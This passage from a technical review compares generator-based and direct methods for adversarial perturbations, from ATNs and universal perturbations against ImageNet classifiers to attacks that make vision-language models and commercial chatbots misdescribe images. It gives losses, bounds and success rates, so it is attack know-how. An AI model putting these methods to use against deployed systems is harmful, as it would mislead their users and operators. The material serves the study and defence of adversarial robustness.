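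Baluja and Fischer suggest that the networks concentrate their changes in detailed regions because the image loss is already high there. The arithmetic of L2 distance only partly supports this. Suppose that blurring produces an error with a norm of 10, and that the network adds an unrelated adversarial change with a norm of 3. The total is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4, so the adversarial change adds only 0.4 to the loss, whereas it would add 3 to a perfect copy. This difference could be one reason why Base-Deconv did better as an autoencoder. But the total is the same whether the change falls on the dog or on the sky, and squared L2 distance would rise by 9 with or without the blurring. The preference for detailed regions may come from the classifier instead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with hybrid images, for example, fine detail influenced the label more than coarse content did.

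### Corner patterns and a ghostly soccer ball

The perturbation ATNs left more of the photograph intact. They made large changes in a small region, usually along the edges or in the corners. The results often resembled DeepDream, a Google technique from 2015 that repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, until fragments of objects appear. When Conv-FC targeted "soccer ball", part of a ghostly ball appeared in the lower left corner of every picture. The pattern changed the label of some pictures but not others.

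Baluja and Fischer think the networks put their changes at the borders because changes there are less likely to disturb the classifier's other leading classes, whose order the output loss is meant to preserve. Results from Poursaeed and colleagues point to another cause, the choice of norm. They trained generators to produce a single pattern for all images, with a loss that did not preserve the order of classes. The pattern included a bird-like shape in the top left under an L2 limit of 2,000, but spread over the whole image under an L-infinity limit of 10.

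Under an L2 limit, a generator can make larger changes if it alters fewer pixels. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a norm of 2,000 allows a change of about 5 levels everywhere, or about 23 levels within a square of 50 by 50 pixels. Under an L-infinity limit, leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to the others. The ATN's image loss is also an L2 distance, so it may encourage compact patterns by itself. However, Poursaeed and colleagues' two examples also used different generators and target models, so the norm may not be the only reason for the contrast.

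Base-Deconv's architecture may also have contributed. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position. If the output doesn't depend on what is in the picture, it can vary from place to place mainly because of the blank padding around the borders, so a fixed pattern is easiest to draw there. Conv-FC's last layer, by contrast, can set each pixel separately, and Baluja and Fischer attribute its coherent soccer ball to this.

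### Why one pattern served for every photograph

Each perturbation ATN, of either kind, learned to apply roughly the same change in the same place to every photograph, largely regardless of its content. Two networks with the same target class still produced quite different patterns. The autoencoding ATNs changed each photograph differently.

An autoencoding ATN has to use its input, because it could not redraw the photograph otherwise. A perturbation ATN adds the output of G to the photograph, so G can ignore its input and produce the same perturbation for every image. Neither part of the loss penalises this, because the image loss depends only on the size of the change and the output loss is low whenever the classifier gives the desired answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already shown that a single perturbation can mislead a classifier on most images, so a G with constant output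 can be a good solution.

This solution is also probably easy to find. Each training step averages the gradients from 20 photographs, so changes that help with only one photograph tend to cancel out, while changes that push most of them towards the target class add up. A network would therefore learn the shared pattern first, and 6,400 steps may not have been enough to learn much more, but Baluja and Fischer did not test longer training.

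If the pattern is really constant, the attacker can store it and add it to each new image instead of running the ATN again. Baluja and Fischer judged the similarity from pictures of the changes. They did not take the pattern from one photograph and measure its success on others, so it's unclear how much the remaining variation contributed to the attack's success.

Computing a perturbation does not always lead to this outcome. Poursaeed and colleagues trained targeted generators against Inception-v3 with an L-infinity limit of 10, and averaged the results over ten randomly chosen classes. Generators that received the photograph succeeded on 89.1% of images, while a single shared pattern succeeded on 52.0%. The perturbations made for individual photographs contained features of both the photograph and the target class. The hard limit may have helped produce this adaptation. An ATN can make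 a weak shared pattern work on more images by strengthening it, though this increases the image loss. A generator already at a fixed limit can improve only by using the allowed change better, for instance by adapting it to each photograph.

Access to the photograph mattered less in untargeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues report that their input-dependent generators converged to simple patterns that worked on most images. At the same limit, the input-dependent generators had a fooling ratio of 80.8% against VGG-16, compared with 83.7% for a shared pattern. Against VGG-19, the ratios were 84.1% and 80.1%. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so a shared pattern has more ways to succeed.

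Some authors use "universal" more broadly. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) counts input-dependent generators as universal attacks too, because the same trained network works on any image. By that definition, every ATN is universal, including the autoencoding ones that change each photograph differently.

The shared patterns also qualify Baluja and Fischer's claim that ATNs produce unusually diverse adversarial images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the claim as a general advantage of the method. Baluja and Fischer showed varied examples, drawn at random from the successful attacks, but did not measure diversity. Much of the variety came from using several architectures and target classes, and a single perturbation ATN offers very little. This matters because they propose mixing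 ATN outputs into a classifier's training data so that it learns to resist a wider range of attacks. They did not test this, but it would probably need autoencoding ATNs or a regularly replaced set of perturbation ATNs. Their proposal does include replacing any ATN that stops succeeding.

### Missing limits, baselines and timings

As with the digits, β does not cap the perturbation, and Baluja and Fischer report no average size for it. Poursaeed and colleagues criticise the missing limit because the changes could be detectable without one. The 92.1% for the soccer ball also includes the effect of any blurring and checkerboarding the network introduced. Blurring alone is very unlikely to explain the result, since it would not make a classifier label nearly every photograph "soccer ball".

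Either form can work with a hard limit. Poursaeed and colleagues multiply the generator's output by min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖), which shrinks any perturbation that is too large. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, let the generator redraw the whole image and then pull each value back to within ε of the original:

x′ = min( x + ε, max( G(x), x − ε ) )

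followed by clipping to the valid range. If the original value is 200, the redrawn value is 140 and ε is 10, the result is 190. This also limits the damage from blurring, because no edge can lose more than ε at any pixel. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, went a step further with an ATN that redraws the image. Once they had imposed a limit of 16/255, they dropped the image loss altogether.

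The ImageNet experiment also has no per-input attack for comparison, so the table doesn't show whether an ATN does better or worse than optimising each image. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, compared the two approaches on MNIST. They trained a small fully connected attack network, which received the correct label along with the image, and gave it the same L-infinity limit as the fast gradient sign method. With a limit of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the gradient method raised an undefended classifier's error rate to 44.6% and the attack network raised it to 69.7%. With a limit of 0.2, the figures were 93.3% and 99.9%. However, a single gradient step is a weak baseline, and they did not include an iterative attack.

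Dong and colleagues did include iterative attacks, and their results show how much a comparison can depend on the limit. Their best-performing type of ATN had a fooling ratio of 97% against Inception-v3 at a limit of 16/255, compared with 71% for the single-step method and 99% for projected gradient descent. The ATN performed poorly at limits of 2 to 6 levels, while an iterative attack with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, kept a high fooling ratio throughout. Baluja and Fischer did not state a limit, so we cannot tell which of these cases applies to their ATNs.

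The paper gives no measured running times, beyond saying that training an ATN takes hours, compared with weeks for Inception ResNet v2. Its claim that ATNs are faster than the fast gradient sign method depends on the ATN's size, and Conv-FC, its better perturbation network, may be too large. Conv-FC has 233.7 million parameters, about four times as many as Inception ResNet v2, the target model. The other three networks are much smaller than the target. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to speed, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per image, while a fully connected layer uses each one once.

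## Generators that produce one perturbation for every image

Baluja and Fischer's perturbation ATNs converged on a shared pattern, although their training didn't require it. Other researchers have looked for universal perturbations deliberately. The earliest method uses no generator, so it and its simpler successors are a baseline for judging whether a generator is worth training.

### Pushing images over the boundary one at a time

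Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation v gradually from a set of images. It starts at zero, and the algorithm takes each image x in turn:

1. If x + v already has a different label from x, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r, in L2 distance, that gives x + v + r a different label.
3. Replace v with v + r, projected back within the bound.

The algorithm passes over the image set repeatedly until the fooling ratio on that set reaches a chosen threshold. Step 2 uses DeepFool, a per-input attack that treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps towards the nearest decision boundary and repeats. A later update to v can undo an earlier one, so the classifier may return to its original label for an image that v had caused it to mislabel. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that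 the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, for their main results. The fooling ratio on new photographs was within about two percentage points of the ratio on these 10,000. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images.

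They explain this by the geometry of the classifier. On CaffeNet, a random vector with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of the labels, while a universal perturbation of the same norm changed 85%. They then computed the smallest adversarial change for each of many images and found that most of these changes lay close to a subspace spanned by a few directions. A random vector of the same norm, drawn from the span of the 100 leading directions, changed nearly 38% of labels on images not used to find those directions. The classifier's boundaries around different photographs therefore have a lot in common, so a single perturbation can change the labels of many photographs.

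### One gradient step per batch

Solving a separate optimisation problem for each image is slow. Shafahi and colleagues instead adjust v directly to raise the average classification loss:

maximise over v: (1/N) Σᵢ min( J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), b ) subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Each update is one step of projected gradient descent, with the gradient averaged over a batch of images.

The cap b stops a few images from dominating the average loss. The loss J is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it has no upper limit. Without a cap, the optimiser could raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about one image. On Inception-v3, Shafahi and colleagues found that a cap of 9 worked better than none. An image reaches that cap when the probability of its correct label falls to about 0.01%, after which it no longer affects the update.

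Shafahi and colleagues ran the iterative algorithm and the batch method for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity bound of 10. The iterative algorithm cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.7% to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, while the batch method cut it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, the iterative algorithm cut accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds, and the batch method cut it to 22.5% in 953 seconds. They report accuracy because the fooling ratio counts any changed label as a success, even when the change corrects an earlier mistake.

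### Training a network to output the perturbation

In December 2017, before that faster method appeared, three groups published generators for universal perturbations within a few days of each other. All three give a network G random numbers z as input, scale its output to the bound, and add the result to the training images:

x′ = x + v, where v = scale( G(z) )

The target model stays frozen, as in ATN training. The generator's random input contains no information about the photograph, so the perturbation can't adapt to it.

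The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the frozen target model replaces the discriminator, so only the generator is trained. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator loss, but it gave worse results.

### Universal adversarial networks

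Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution for each input. They multiply the generator's output by a factor that starts at about a tenth of the largest value the bound allows, and increase the factor whenever the training loss stops falling. Their untargeted loss adapts the one from Carlini and Wagner:

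max( log p_c − highest log pᵢ among classes i ≠ c ; −κ ) + α‖v‖

Here c is the model's label for the clean image, and p gives the model's probabilities for the altered image. The first term measures c's lead over the most probable other label. All their experiments use κ = 0, so an image stops contributing to this term once its label has changed. The second term favours small perturbations, although the scaling already limits their size.

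Hayes and Danezis ran the iterative algorithm themselves on the same models and with the same bounds as their generator, and measured the target model's error rate on altered images. With an L-infinity bound of 10 on ImageNet, their generator raised VGG-19's error rate to 84.6%, compared with 82.3% for the iterative algorithm. The rates were 88.1% and 87.9% on ResNet-152, and 77.1% and 73.8% on Inception-v3. The gaps were wider on CIFAR-10, at 7 to 9 percentage points.

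Their claim that their method consistently does better holds only for the L-infinity norm. Under an L2 bound, the iterative algorithm caused a higher error rate on new images for four of the six combinations of dataset and model. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, for example, the error rate was 88.6% with the iterative algorithm and 86.0% with the generator.

### Generative adversarial perturbations

Poursaeed and colleagues' generator (GAP) receives a pattern of random values the size of an image. They draw this pattern once, from a uniform distribution, and keep it fixed throughout training. The generator is a network of the kind used to translate one picture into another, and its output shrinks to the bound if it is too large. The untargeted loss is

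−log H

where H is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the correct label. The gradient of log H is the gradient of H divided by H, so an image that the model already gets badly wrong has less influence. This is a softer version of the cap that Shafahi and colleagues later used. An alternative loss, log H computed for the class that the model considers least likely, gave similar results. For a targeted attack, they compute log H for the attacker's class.

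With an L2 bound of 2,000, GAP had a fooling ratio of 93.9% on VGG-16 and 94.9% on VGG-19, compared with 90.3% and 84.5% for the iterative algorithm. On ResNet-152 it did worse, with 79.5% against 88.5%. Poursaeed and colleagues also report that GAP did better on "Inception" under the L-infinity norm, but they compare its result on Inception-v3 with the iterative algorithm's result on Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet), and the two classifiers may not be equally easy to fool.

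Giving GAP the photograph in place of the random pattern made little difference to untargeted attacks on the two VGG classifiers. It mattered more on Inception-v3, where, at a limit of 10, the fooling ratio was 98.3% with the photograph and 82.7% with a shared pattern. The two attacks used different losses, so the photograph may not account for the whole gap.

Poursaeed and colleagues applied both versions to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture. They attacked FCN-8s on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, trying to make it output the same chosen label map for every scene. They measured the share of pixels that the model labeled as on this map.

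| Attack on FCN-8s | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier iterative universal attack | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| GAP, one shared perturbation | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| GAP, photograph as input | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

The shared perturbation and the iterative attack performed almost equally well. Access to the photograph helped most at the tightest limit. The shared perturbation visibly resembled the target map.

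Their running times are harder to interpret. With the photograph as input, generating a perturbation against Inception-v3 took 0.28 milliseconds. For the street scenes, the same type of generator took 336 milliseconds, and U-Net, an alternative that needs less computation, took 133. Their street scenes have about six times as many pixels as a standard Inception-v3 input, but the same type of generator took 1,200 times as long. They don't explain the difference, and may not have measured the two times in the same way. For a universal perturbation, the running time hardly matters because the generator needs to run only once.

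### NAG and the diversity loss

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, wanted a generator that could produce many different universal perturbations for the same classifier. NAG, short for "network for adversary generation", takes ten numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Its last layer computes 10 · tanh, which keeps every change within 10 levels without any separate scaling. The training loss has two parts:

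L = −log(1 − p_c) + λ · L_d

The first part decreases as the model assigns less probability to its original label c. The second part, the diversity loss L_d, discourages the generator from producing the same perturbation every time. To compute it, the training program draws a batch of perturbations and adds one to each photograph, then shuffles the perturbations so that every photograph receives a different one. L_d is the negative of the distance between the target model's two outputs for each photograph, summed over the batch. Training therefore favours perturbations that push the same photograph towards different wrong labels.

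The comparison uses the model's output probabilities rather than the pixels. Mopuri and colleagues also tried comparing activations in two earlier layers. This changed the fooling ratio by less than two percentage points, but the perturbations looked most varied with the output probabilities.

To measure diversity, they counted how many labels made up 95% of the model's answers on altered images. For VGG-F the count was 257 with NAG and 173 with the iterative algorithm. Raising λ increases variety at the expense of the fooling ratio, as their results on ResNet-50 show:

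| Weight λ on diversity | Fooling ratio | Labels making up 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

The main experiments used λ = 1. The next table compares fooling ratios on ImageNet at an L-infinity bound of 10. Each NAG figure is an average over 100 perturbations from one generator.

| Target model | Iterative algorithm | GAP | NAG |
|---|---|---|---|
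| CaffeNet | 93.3% | – | 96.4% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | – | 94.1% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 83.7% | 77.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | – | 90.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | – | 87.2% |

NAG used 10,000 training photographs, as many as the iterative algorithm, and outperformed it on every model except VGG-16. Its performance depended heavily on the amount of training data. On ResNet-152, its fooling ratio rose from 61.5% with 1,000 photographs to 91.2% with 50,000.

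Hayes and Danezis list their 84.6% on VGG-19 alongside the two generators' figures in this table. But their figure is an error rate, and VGG-19 already misclassifies 29% of clean photographs, so these figures can't be used to rank the three methods.

### Fixed or varying noise

A generator trained on one fixed pattern, as in GAP, produces one perturbation. To get another, the attacker would probably have to train again with a new pattern, because the network was never trained on other inputs. A generator trained on fresh random numbers at every step can produce a new perturbation in a single pass.

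This flexibility seems to have little effect on the attack's strength. Hayes and Danezis trained their generator both ways on CIFAR-10, and the error rates differed by at most one percentage point. However, their loss contains no diversity term, and their ImageNet perturbations became more alike in structure during training, though never identical. Mopuri and colleagues generated perturbations at ten points on the line between two random inputs. The pattern changed gradually, and the fooling ratio stayed high throughout.

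Direct methods can also produce variety. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the images. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Mopuri and colleagues nevertheless found that perturbations from this algorithm look very similar. Both findings can be true, because shifting a fine texture by a few pixels can make it nearly perpendicular to the original without changing its appearance much. The iterative algorithm has to start again for every new pattern, while NAG produces one almost instantly.

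A large supply of perturbations is mainly useful for training classifiers to resist them. Hayes and Danezis tested this on CIFAR-10 by alternately retraining VGG-19 on their generator's output and training a new generator against the retrained classifier. After each retraining, the classifier correctly labelled nearly all of the altered images it had been trained to resist, but the next generator misled it again. Over 20 rounds, the attack's success fell by only 25%.

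### What the network adds to a single array

If the attacker needs only one perturbation, the generator is an indirect way to find it. The perturbation is just an array of numbers. With z fixed, the generator's weights θ determine these numbers, and every result has to lie within the same bound that limits a direct search. If R(v) is the average attack loss on the training images, then

min over θ of R( scale(G_θ(z)) ) ≥ min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of R(v)

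The generator's best perturbation can be no better on the training images than the best one that exists. A generator can still do better than a direct search in practice, if adjusting its weights avoids poor solutions where the direct search gets stuck. Its perturbation could also work better on new images, because changing one weight alters many pixels together, which may favour regular patterns over details that fit only the training images.

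The results from 2017 can't settle this, because all three groups compared their generators with the iterative algorithm, which Shafahi and colleagues later beat without a generator. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) offers a better comparison. It gives fooling ratios on AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, for perturbations made with the full training set and with only 500 images:

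| Method | Full training set | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative algorithm | 84.3% | 48.7% |
| GAP | 88.6% | 84.0% |
| SPGD (batch gradients) | 96.3% | 89.2% |
| Dynamic maximin (the paper's own method) | 97.2% | 96.1% |

With less data, GAP lost 4.6 points and SPGD lost 7.1, so the generator may tend to produce patterns that carry over to new images. But SPGD still outperformed GAP with 500 images, and the paper's own method, which also optimises the perturbation directly, lost only 1.1 points. At least on this classifier, a generator was not the best way to find a single perturbation.

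### Universal perturbations for vision-language models

Recent work has shifted to attacking models that connect images with text. Many of these models build on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar embeddings for a picture and its matching caption. CLIP can classify a picture by finding the label whose embedding is closest. A universal perturbation against such a model is meant to move every picture's embedding away from that of its matching text.

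In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that GAP consistently did better than the iterative algorithm against vision-language models, even after they replaced the algorithm's DeepFool step with projected gradient descent. They credit this to generators' ability to model distributions. Their own generator, C-PGC, turns fixed noise and caption embeddings into a perturbation, and a second generator chooses one word to substitute in the text. The loss pushes each altered image away from its own captions and towards unrelated ones.

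With an image bound of 12/255, C-PGC made ALBEF, a vision-language model, fail on 90.1% of the caption searches it had previously got right. The rate was 69.8% for GAP and 78.0% for ETU, which optimises an image perturbation without a generator. ETU also beat GAP on four of the other five models when each attack had access to the target model, which is evidence against a general advantage for generators. C-PGC's new loss explains at least part of its lead, since its success rate on ALBEF fell to 76.5% without the term that compares images with captions. Fang and colleagues did not use the full loss to optimise a perturbation directly, so their results don't show how much the generator contributes.

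Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, returned to direct optimisation, repeatedly adjusting one perturbation by the sign of the gradient to make the embeddings of the clean and altered images less similar. They tested it on nine CLIP image encoders that had not been used to create it, and measured the relative loss of accuracy, so that a fall from 80% to 20% would count as 75%. With a bound of 12/255 and a single surrogate encoder, the average loss over eight datasets was 48.4%, close to the 51.6% for C-PGC's best image perturbation. The average rose to 69.2% when drawing on 16 surrogates and to 75.6% when drawing on 64.

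To reduce computation, X-Transfer uses only some of the surrogates at each step, favouring those that the perturbation has not yet misled. Choosing at random from the 16 still gave 66.9%, so most of the gain comes from the number of surrogates. Using one surrogate per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8. A generator could, in principle, train against the same collection.

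Success also depended on the type of surrogate. Perturbations made on convolutional encoders did poorly against vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, while those made on transformers could also mislead convolutional encoders. Perturbations that the 2025 maximin method made on a vision transformer likewise misled convolutional classifiers, with higher fooling ratios than those from three other direct methods.

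The X-Transfer perturbations also affected chatbots that use image encoders, but unevenly. The 64-surrogate version cut BLIP2's standard captioning score by 64% on one dataset and LLaVA-7B's by 30%. On a set of questions about photographs, it cut MiniGPT-4's accuracy by only 4%. Huang and colleagues noticed that many of the patterns resembled buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, although the attack had no target. CLIP encoders associated the patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese.

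Other work extends universal attacks to new kinds of input. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines an image perturbation with a replacement word that works across many sentences, and *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that receive several images at once. It is less clear how much the choice of training images matters. Huang and colleagues found that their results did not depend on it, whereas *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its targeted perturbations transferred less well to other datasets than to other models.

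Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, designed targeted perturbations to make commercial chatbots with secret weights describe any picture as though it were a chosen target image. They optimised each perturbation on 20 pictures, using open image encoders as surrogates and a bound of 16/255, then tested it on 30 new ones. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged the chatbot's descriptions of the perturbed picture and the target sufficiently similar. The success rate was 61.7% on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. Perturbations from a strong per-input attack, reused on new pictures, had a success rate of only 3.3% on GPT-4o.

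Their method also amortises some of the work without a generator. They first run the attack for many targets and repeatedly move a shared starting perturbation towards the average result. Starting from this perturbation, 50 rounds of optimisation for a new target gave a success rate of 54.7% on GPT-4o. Starting from zero gave 25.0% after 50 rounds and 52.0% after 300. Lu and colleagues do not count the computation needed to prepare the shared perturbation, so the saving depends on how many targets the attacker has.

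## Realistic changes and models the generator has not seen

The generators described so far limit the norm of their changes, which is a poor measure of what people notice. Most also attack the same classifier they trained against. AdvGAN, from 2018, added a second network to make altered images look realistic and a way to attack a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Later generators are designed to transfer to models the attacker has never queried.

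### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, pass each altered image to two networks. The generator G receives an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The frozen target model classifies x + G(x), while a discriminator D, which trains alongside the generator, tries to distinguish the result from unaltered images. The generator minimises

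L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β are weights. Each term has a different purpose:

- L_adv, the misclassification loss, falls as the target model moves towards the attacker's class. In the experiments it is the penalty from Carlini and Wagner's attack.
- L_GAN, the realism loss, falls as the discriminator becomes less able to distinguish altered images from real ones.
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) penalises perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen value c.

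An ATN's image loss penalises every change, however small, whereas the hinge loss is zero until the perturbation's norm exceeds c. The hinge loss doesn't rule out large perturbations either, so Xiao and colleagues also imposed L-infinity limits in their tests. These were 0.3 on MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, the full loss gave a targeted success rate of 98.3%. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% with only the misclassification loss and a plain L2 penalty. The last version resembles an ATN's objective without the reranking. The realism loss made the attack more successful, which is odd because it gives the generator an extra requirement to meet. Xiao and colleagues don't explain this, and adding a discriminator had the opposite effect on Poursaeed and colleagues' generator.

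To test realism, Xiao and colleagues made 100 altered photographs that Inception-v3 classified as a randomly chosen wrong class. They showed crowdworkers each one beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about what guessing would produce. However, the L-infinity limit was only 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. People would probably struggle to see changes that small from any generator, and the study did not include one trained without a discriminator for comparison.

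### Retraining a surrogate as the generator learns

Like an ATN, AdvGAN no longer needs the target model once training ends. Xiao and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack.

If the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs, AdvGAN, much like Karim and colleagues' generator, trains against a surrogate that imitates those outputs. This imitation is called distillation. In static distillation, the attacker trains the surrogate once, on ordinary images. The surrogate may then agree with the target model on ordinary images but not on altered ones, so the generator can learn changes that mislead only the surrogate.

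Dynamic distillation corrects the surrogate as the generator learns, by repeating two steps:

1. Update the generator and discriminator against the current surrogate.
2. Submit the newly altered images to the target model, along with the originals, and retrain the surrogate to match its outputs.

The table gives AdvGAN's targeted success rates on three digit classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

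| Attack | MNIST, model A | MNIST, model B | MNIST, model C | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-white-box | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Black-box, dynamic distillation | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Black-box, static distillation | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

Dynamic distillation made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. Static distillation came close only on model C, probably because the surrogate shared that model's architecture. The dynamic version needs regular access to the target model throughout training, so an attacker who cannot query the target cannot use this method.

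### What AdvGAN's 92.76% measures

The abstract of AdvGAN's paper reports first place in a public MNIST black-box challenge with "92.76% accuracy". This figure is the defended model's accuracy under attack, not the attack's success rate, so a lower number is better for the attacker. Mądry and colleagues had trained the model to resist adversarial images. Under AdvGAN's black-box attack, it misclassified 7.24% of digits, including any it would have misread anyway.

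The semi-white-box version of AdvGAN was the strongest of the four attacks, but the defended model still classified 88.93% of the digits correctly. Its accuracy was 91.69% under an optimiser-based attack, 93.66% under projected gradient descent and 95.23% under the fast gradient sign method.

Xiao and colleagues got similar results with other defended models. They trained AdvGAN against undefended classifiers, then tested its images on versions trained on adversarial examples. AdvGAN's success rates were 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It did better than both per-input attacks in 14 of 15 cases, but all three attacks usually failed.

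### Testing ATNs on other classifiers

To measure transfer, Baluja and Fischer took digits altered by ATNs trained against their main classifier and gave them to four other classifiers, without first querying the new models or training the ATNs further. In a second experiment, they trained ATNs against three classifiers at once, with an output loss for each. The table shows the targeted success rates, with an asterisk for each classifier used in training.

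| ATN training | Main classifier | Alternate 0 | Alternate 1 | Alternate 2 | Alternate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, β = 0.005 | 82.5%* | 15.7% | 16.1% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Three classifiers, β = 0.005 | 93.6%* | 34.7% | 88.1%* | 82.7%* | 64.1% |
| Three classifiers, β = 0.010 | 89.9%* | 37.9% | 83.9%* | 78.7%* | 70.2% |

Alternate 0 has the same architecture as the main classifier and differs only in its random starting weights. It was still no easier to mislead than the others, so the ATNs must have fitted their changes to one particular set of weights.

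Training on three classifiers roughly doubled the success rate on both unseen ones. Baluja and Fischer suggest that training on more classifiers might help further. But part of the gain could come from larger changes to the digits, because the image loss counts for less against three output losses than against one. This would explain why the success rate on the main classifier rose from 82.5% to 93.6%. However, the heavier penalty on distortion, β = 0.010, gave slightly better transfer than β = 0.005, so larger changes did not always help.

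It is also somewhat unclear which ATNs they compared. The second of their three designs is named in the caption for the single-classifier test, but the figures match the main results for the third. If the second experiment did use the second design, the ATNs being compared differ in both design and training.

### Measuring the change from the clean image

Later generators try to improve transfer through the loss, often with only one surrogate. Naseer and colleagues' generator, from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, maximises what they call relativistic cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's logits for the altered image, which we can call a′. The relativistic version subtracts the logits a for the clean image:

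J_rel = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

Here y is the correct class, and the sum runs over all classes k. The loss is high when the perturbation has lowered the correct class's logit relative to the others.

The relativistic loss gives a strong training signal even when the surrogate is confident. Suppose a surrogate with 1,000 classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, and the generator hasn't yet changed the image. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has a size of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. In the relativistic loss, the logit differences between the changed and original images are all zero, so each class gets a probability of 1/1,000 and the gradient has a size of 0.999.

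Naseer and colleagues argue that the loss also teaches the generator a contrast between clean and altered images that depends less on the content of the training images. This is mainly a reason to expect transfer to new kinds of image, since nothing in the formula would make the perturbation suit a second classifier.

In practice, the relativistic loss helped modestly against unseen classifiers. The generators were trained against ResNet-152 on paintings instead of photographs, then tested on ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 10. On four unseen classifiers, generators trained with ordinary cross-entropy had fooling ratios of 66.5% to 79.2%, and the relativistic loss raised each ratio by 7 to 9 percentage points.

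Transfer also depended on the surrogate model. After training on ImageNet photographs against ResNet-152, the generator had a fooling ratio of 95.4% on VGG-16. When it was trained against VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-152, the ratio was 52.6%, lower than the 63.4% for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' iterative universal algorithm.

In the hardest test, the surrogate was a network for a different task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The generator, trained on comics with a bound of 10, had a fooling ratio of 33.7% on ResNet-50, compared with 18.1% for random noise. Naseer and colleagues cite higher figures in their conclusion, about 72% and 88%, but these come from a bound of 32, where noise alone changed 47% of ResNet-50's labels and 61% of VGG-19's.

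A perturbation that transfers well to ordinary classifiers may be a poor choice against classifiers trained on adversarial images. Training the generator for longer improved transfer to an ordinary classifier but reduced transfer to an adversarially trained version of the same classifier. Smoothing the generator's output had the opposite effect. For a generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3, with a bound of 16, smoothing raised the success rate on one adversarially trained model from 69.3% to 85.2% and lowered it on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6%.

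### Disturbing internal features

A classifier's last layers are specific to its list of classes, but its middle layers respond to textures and shapes that are useful for many tasks. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which introduced the LTP generator, identifies these mid-level features as common ground between architectures. LTP maximises

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖²

where F gives the activations of one chosen middle layer in the surrogate. The loss uses no labels or class scores. If another network computes similar features from the image, a perturbation that disrupts them in the surrogate should disrupt them there too, whatever that network does with them afterwards.

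*NAT* (2025) analyzed LTP's effect on the surrogate and found that the generator mostly disrupted a few neurons that respond to closely related concepts, leaving most others unaffected. The squared distance allows this because changing one activation by 10 counts as much as changing 100 activations by 1 each. A model that relies on other features might therefore be unaffected. NAT instead trains generators against individual neurons.

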